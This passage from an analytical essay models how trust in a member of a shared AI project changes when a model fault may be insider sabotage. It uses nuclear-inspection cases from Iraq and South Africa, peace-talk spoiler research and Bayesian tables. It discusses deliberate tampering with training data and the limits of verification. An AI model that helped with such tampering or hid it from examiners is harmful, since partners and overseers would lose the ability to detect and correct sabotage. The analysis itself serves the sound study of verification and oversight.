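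Earlier trust also affected how inspectors treated ambiguous evidence. In South Africa they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site and traced it to contamination in a workshop. In Iraq's case, samples became contaminated at the IAEA itself and led to false accusations. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such false alarms, which limits its use for a dispute that may begin with one. Even without bias, the same fault reduces trust more when a member starts with less of it. The fault that lowered trust in A from 0.95 to 0.86 would have lowered it to 0.25 if it had started at 0.5.

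Iraq made the mistake of destroying the records that could have cleared it. South Africa destroyed its weapons documents but kept the plant's operating records, which let inspectors check its account. Inspectors in Iraq also destroyed evidence too early, blowing up buildings before they knew what had happened inside. When they later asked about things the inspectors themselves had destroyed, Iraq often replied that they should already know.

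### Unwilling or unable to stop sabotage

Suppose an examiner finds that one of A's researchers caused the fault on purpose. A's government may have ordered the sabotage, tolerated it or failed to prevent it.

Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, modelled a similar problem in peace talks. While moderates on two sides negotiate, extremists on one side, known as spoilers, attack to wreck the talks. The other side does not know whether the moderates could have prevented the attack. Kydd and Walter found that spoilers are more likely to succeed when the other side believes the moderates are strong than when it believes they are weak, because strong moderates should have been able to stop them.

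The same reasoning applies to A. Suppose that sabotage by insiders occurs 60% of the time if a government makes no effort to prevent it, and that a trustworthy government's efforts reduce this to 10% if it is strong but only to 50% if it is weak. If trust in A starts at 0.95, it changes as follows.

| Cases of insider sabotage | Trust if partners think A is strong | Trust if partners think A is weak |
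|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Two | 0.35 | 0.93 |

A member with a strong security service therefore gets less benefit of the doubt. It could claim that it was unable to stop the culprit, but this is cheap talk, because an unwilling government would make the same claim. Even an honest government is a risky partner if it is weak, since in this example the chance of further sabotage is still 50%.

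Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq's leadership had serious trouble controlling its subordinates, some of whom feared Saddam's anger if they disclosed too much, even with permission. Iraq may have suffered from seeming to be under his full control, because outsiders who believed this had reason to treat each official's obstruction as proof of his policy. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts Braut-Hegghammer's finding but argues that her account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement.

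Partners can limit the damage by expecting some sabotage. American University (2016) reports similar advice to negotiators from a researcher on civil wars: violence by spoilers may not mean the other side has lost interest in peace. Reiter (2016) finds that spoilers threaten peace only under specific conditions, and that their attacks often expose flaws in an agreement and lead the parties to recommit to it. A government that is merely weak still has reason to let its partners vet its staff or take over the work nearest the fault, which an unwilling government would find hard to accept.

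### What an innocent member can offer

A needs offers that a saboteur would be less likely to make. In the first example, the fault was three times as likely if A was a saboteur as if A was innocent. An offer that innocent members are three times as likely to make as saboteurs would cancel the fault's effect and restore trust to 0.95.

| Offer | Why a saboteur might refuse | What remains unproven |
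|---|---|---|
| Giving an examiner a full copy of its records immediately | It would have no time to remove traces | Whether the records were accurate and complete to begin with |
| Showing how often its national models have the same fault | Those models may not have it | Whether it left out runs that would look bad |
| Letting partners repeat part of the training without its data | The fault might disappear | Whether bad data was an accident |
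| Letting partners vet or replace its staff | It would lose its agents | Whether the government knew about a culprit |
| Reporting faults that nobody else has found | They might lead partners to its plan | Whether it is hiding worse ones |

The timing of an offer matters as well as its content. A government that hands over its records before anyone knows the cause of the fault takes a greater risk than one that waits until it knows the records are harmless. Repeating the training without A's data helps A most if the fault returns, because the data cannot then be the only cause. If the fault disappears, the data probably caused it, but careless labelling might have the same effect as deliberate tampering.

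None of these offers could show that A had disclosed everything. An inspector who worked on South Africa recalled in an interview with PNNL, an American national laboratory, that colleagues had concluded that "correctness is not good enough" and that they also had to check completeness. In South Africa, they could compare the uranium that entered a plant with what came out. Members of a lab could account for data and computing power in a similar way, but this would not reveal why someone had included a harmful example.

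Volunteering a second fault can raise trust in A, even though the fault is itself evidence against A. Suppose an innocent member that knew of such a fault would report it half the time, and a saboteur a tenth of the time. A's report would then raise trust from 0.86 to 0.91. If the partners instead found the fault themselves and inferred nothing from A's silence, trust would fall to 0.68. Iraq mostly admitted what others already knew, so its admissions earned it little trust. An innocent member will volunteer more only if it expects credit for doing so. If its partners treat every new admission as further proof of guilt, it has the same reason as a saboteur to stay silent.
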